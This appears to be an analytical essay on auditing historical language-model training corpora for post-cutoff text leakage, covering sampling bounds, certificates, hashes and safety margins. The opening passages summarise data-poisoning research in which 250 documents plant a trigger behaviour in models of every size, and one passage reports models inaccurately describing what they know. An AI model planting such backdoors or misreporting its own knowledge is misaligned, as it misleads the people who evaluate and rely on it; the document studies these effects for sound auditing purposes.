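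Models of every size learned the behaviour from 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They did not learn it from 100. Whether they learned it depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the corpus. The largest model had the same number of parameters as talkie and read about as many tokens, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its text.

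That is about 420,000 tokens, and a residue of 0.04% would be nearly 250 times as much. No practical random sample could rule out as few as 420,000 tokens, because by the rule of three the sample would need almost 1.9 million passages, all of them clean.

An ordinary fact differs from a planted trigger in several ways, some of which make it harder to learn:

- The trigger never occurs in clean text, so nothing contradicts it. A late statement about who is president has to compete with thousands of earlier statements about previous presidents. A new name, such as that of a drug or a treaty, has less competition and is more like a trigger.

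- The poisoned documents all teach the same simple response. A thousand late books on different subjects may mention any one fact only a few times.

- A single late document can repeat a fact many times. A congressional journal might mention the same act on dozens of pages, so counting documents can understate the exposure.

- Many historical models read their corpus more than once. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM for 2.59 passes, so it read each late document two or three times.

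In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues used a trigger that made a model switch to German, and found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the behaviour. Documents from after the cutoff date may therefore have less effect if they appear early in training than if they appear near the end.

Research on facts gives no single threshold comparable to the 250 documents. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) taught models about invented entities using 200 to 300 short documents per entity in each language, or only about 5,000 tokens at roughly 20 tokens per document. That number was generous rather than a minimum, and the paper cites earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li in which five rewordings of a fact were enough. Varied wording matters because a model trained on only one wording of a fact may be able to repeat the sentence but not answer a question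 about it.

*From Data to Knowledge* (2025) argues that there may be no clear point at which a model has learned a fact. It measures how the chance of correct recall rises with the number of times a fact appears in training, using small models trained on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia. On this view, every leaked mention of a fact from after the cutoff makes the model slightly more likely to recall it, and a test with one question per fact will detect only the facts the model is more likely to recall.

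Removing a whole subject is also hard. *DETER* (2026) tried to keep medical knowledge out of a model. It cites a finding by Shilov and colleagues that a model gets much better at predicting text on a filtered subject when even a few documents on it slip through. The threshold that best balanced missed documents against false alarms would have left 15% of the medical documents in the corpus, so *DETER* used a much stricter one that removed a fifth of all the text.

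Together, these results show that a low percentage of late documents doesn't guarantee that a model has learned nothing about later events, particularly if those documents are about the same thing. They don't show that 250 late documents would teach a vintage model about the Second World War.

### Showing that the residue does not matter

To certify that a corpus is fit for a particular test, the builder can concentrate on the subject of that test. If the test is whether a model could derive general relativity, the builder would use a deliberately loose search to collect every document that mentions gravitation, starlight or the speed of light, then check each document's date against its title page. If the search returned 5,000 documents, a small team could read them all. The rest of the corpus would need much less attention, although the search could still miss a passing reference in an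 unrelated document.

The model itself then needs testing. A model may know a fact without using it, so *Auditing Future-Memory Use in Point-in-Time Language Agents* (2026) tests for both. It first asks models directly about companies' later revenues, then gives them pairs of financial tasks with the same dates and figures, one showing the company's real name and the other hiding it. If a model does better with the real name, it may be using what it remembers about the company, whereas equal results suggest that its memory made little difference.

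Finding no difference between periods doesn't show that a corpus is clean if the test is imprecise. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1's forecasts for periods that its training data might cover with those for later periods. The success rates were 74.4% and 72.8%, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −5.3 to +8.5 percentage points. The periods also differed in how many papers they contained and perhaps in how hard their topics were. The paper therefore does not claim that its benchmark is free of contamination, which seems right.

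A model's own account of what it knows is unreliable. In Nie's tests, models often understated what they knew, and sometimes claimed to know facts from up to seven quarters after their knowledge ended. Nie concludes that neither such reports, nor an instruction to ignore later events, nor the developer's stated cutoff can show that a back-test is free of leaks.

### What builders claim

| Project | Statement | Type of claim | Main weakness |
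|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | "Contamination-free by construction" | Zero, as worded | Its makers report several leaks |
| TypewriterLM | Eliminating all leakage "remains challenging" | None | No estimate of the rate |
| Constantin's model | "Best effort" at a 1900 cutoff | None | Describes the work and not the result |
| bellechat | Contamination below 0.01% | Bounded | No search terms or unit |
| Wieszcz-XIX | Known residue of 0.04–0.38%, plus further risk | Bounded for one source | No rate for the scanned documents |

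The statement about talkie is more reasonable in context. Levine and colleagues are discussing tests whose answers may already be in a model's training data, and their example is writing programs in Python. Python was released in 1991, so a book from the 1940s could not teach it to a model. The vintage models' correct programs were also all single lines or slight changes to an example, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus, as one would expect if no Python had leaked. The phrase is therefore a plausible fitness claim for programming tests. It would be wrong for a test of whether talkie can predict events in the 1930s or 1940s, because its known leaks are about those decades.

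Kocur's statement is the most careful. It defines "trained on pre-1918 text" to mean that the dates come from catalogues, an audit checked the content and sources, and there is a known residue and "a residual risk beyond it". The known residue covers only Wolne Lektury, and even its upper figure would not include a modern editor's notes on an older author.

Kocur's account is unusually open, but for the other 291,655 documents he offers only evidence from filters and from reading suspicious cases, with no random sample to bound the rate of late documents. Reading a random sample of 3,000 would take perhaps 100 hours and, if all were clean, would limit the late documents in the scanned part to about 290.

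### What a credible certificate would contain

A certificate is useful only if somebody else can check it. A builder would need to publish at least these records:

- **The claim.** The cutoff date, the type of claim, the unit (documents, passages or tokens) and, for a fitness claim, the intended use.

- **The date rule.** Which date the builder used for reprints, translations, serials and undated works.

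- **A list of documents.** Each document's identifier, source and recorded date, with the evidence for that date. Where copyright prevents publication of the text, the builder can usually still publish this list. Kocur released one without restrictions, on the grounds that identifiers and sizes are facts.

- **The filters and what they removed.** The word lists, thresholds and excluded documents, together with documents that came close to exclusion. Kocur's software records the settings behind each rejection based on a document's content, so changing a rule reopens the decisions that it affects.

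- **The sample.** How the builder chose it, how many samples came before it, the readers' instructions, every judgment, and the results for planted documents.

- **Known leaks.** What they are, how they got in, and whether the model read them.

- **Later training.** The instruction examples and any modern model that wrote, chose or graded them.

The certificate also has to cover the exact text used to train the model. If a builder finds 500 late documents after training and deletes them from the published corpus, the model has still been trained on them. Kocur avoided this mismatch by auditing before training and leaving the 90 late translations in the released version, because the model had already been trained on them.

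*A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System* (2026) proposes that, before comparing models, the evaluator fix the historical date and record a hash of the corpus and of the model. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the code. The evaluator puts the hashes and the date in a single list and publishes a program that checks the hashes. A hash can show that the audited corpus is the same one used in training, though not that its documents are old.

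The paper also covers systems that search documents or remember earlier sessions, since a modern ranking model can add hindsight to a search of old texts. When a company offers a model without records of what went into it, outsiders can compare its answers, but no one can certify that its hidden contents are historical unless the developer gives an auditor access.

The random sample should be drawn using a number that nobody could know when the corpus was frozen, such as the result of a later public lottery. This prevents the builder from picking a favorable sample and lets anyone repeat the draw.

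### Safety margins

A builder can also leave a gap between the last text in the corpus and the date in the claim. If the corpus stops at the end of 1920 and the builder claims only that it has nothing from after 1930, the claim is still true if it includes a 1928 book that a library dated to 1919. The gap allows for small date errors, sets of volumes that took several years to publish, and the period just after a cutoff, when late text is hardest to recognise by its style. It doesn't help with a 1955 book dated to 1905 or a recent introduction to an old novel, so it can't replace the other checks.

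How much is lost by ending a corpus before its cutoff date depends on how the corpus will be used. Hassabis's test allows knowledge up to 1911, so a ten-year margin would end the corpus in 1901. That would remove Einstein's 1905 work on special relativity, which general relativity builds on, and make the test far harder than intended. Losing ten years would matter much less to a linguist studying the nineteenth century.

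Sometimes a builder can apply the margin to the test questions instead. They could keep text up to 1930 and score only forecasts about events after 1940, so that a few stray books from the early 1930s would matter less. This wouldn't be enough for talkie, because some of its leaked information is about 1945 and later.

### Small verified corpora and large audited ones

Checking every document properly is possible if the corpus is small enough. If checking a book's title page, its entry in a second catalogue and any added matter takes ten minutes, one person could check 10,000 books in about 1,700 hours, which is less than a year's work. At 100,000 tokens per book, those books would contain one billion tokens. Checking 260 billion tokens the same way would take one person more than 200 years.

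By the common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, a billion tokens are enough for a model with only 50 million parameters. Kocur's model, with 107 million parameters, produced grammatical Polish, but the scene it described became incoherent within four lines. The existing hand-annotated corpus of Polish from 1830 to 1918 has about one million words, enough by the same rule for only about 100,000 parameters.

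Strict automatic filtering also removes suitable text. Li and colleagues accepted a filter that discarded around 60% of suitable passages in their tests, and still had 88 billion tokens because they started with an enormous web collection. Builders of historical corpora rarely have that much to spare. The Internet Archive lists only about 358,000 Polish items for 1800–1918, and Kocur's collection already had 295,110 documents from the Archive. Keeping 35% of Wieszcz-XIX would leave about 2.4 billion tokens, enough for a model a third the size of the largest one. *DETER* also cites work by Rathi and Radford showing that even weak classifiers can filter effectively if the builder accepts many false alarms, but that the model then does worse on everything.

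A small verified corpus is usually better for a dictionary, a study of spelling or a test of one narrow historical question, because a few late documents could distort the result and a fluent model isn't necessary. A model that can hold a conversation or attempt a scientific discovery needs a large corpus. The realistic aim is then to show that the amount of late text is below a stated limit, and to check the most important subjects carefully.

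A builder can also use the small corpus to check the large one. The builder can reliably measure a filter's false alarms on its verified early documents, which are also better training examples for a dating program than books with unchecked catalogue dates. Before paying to train the full model, the builder could then train two small models of the same size, one on the verified corpus and one on an equal amount of similar text from the large corpus. If only the second model's output names Roosevelt's laws, the large corpus probably has a leak.
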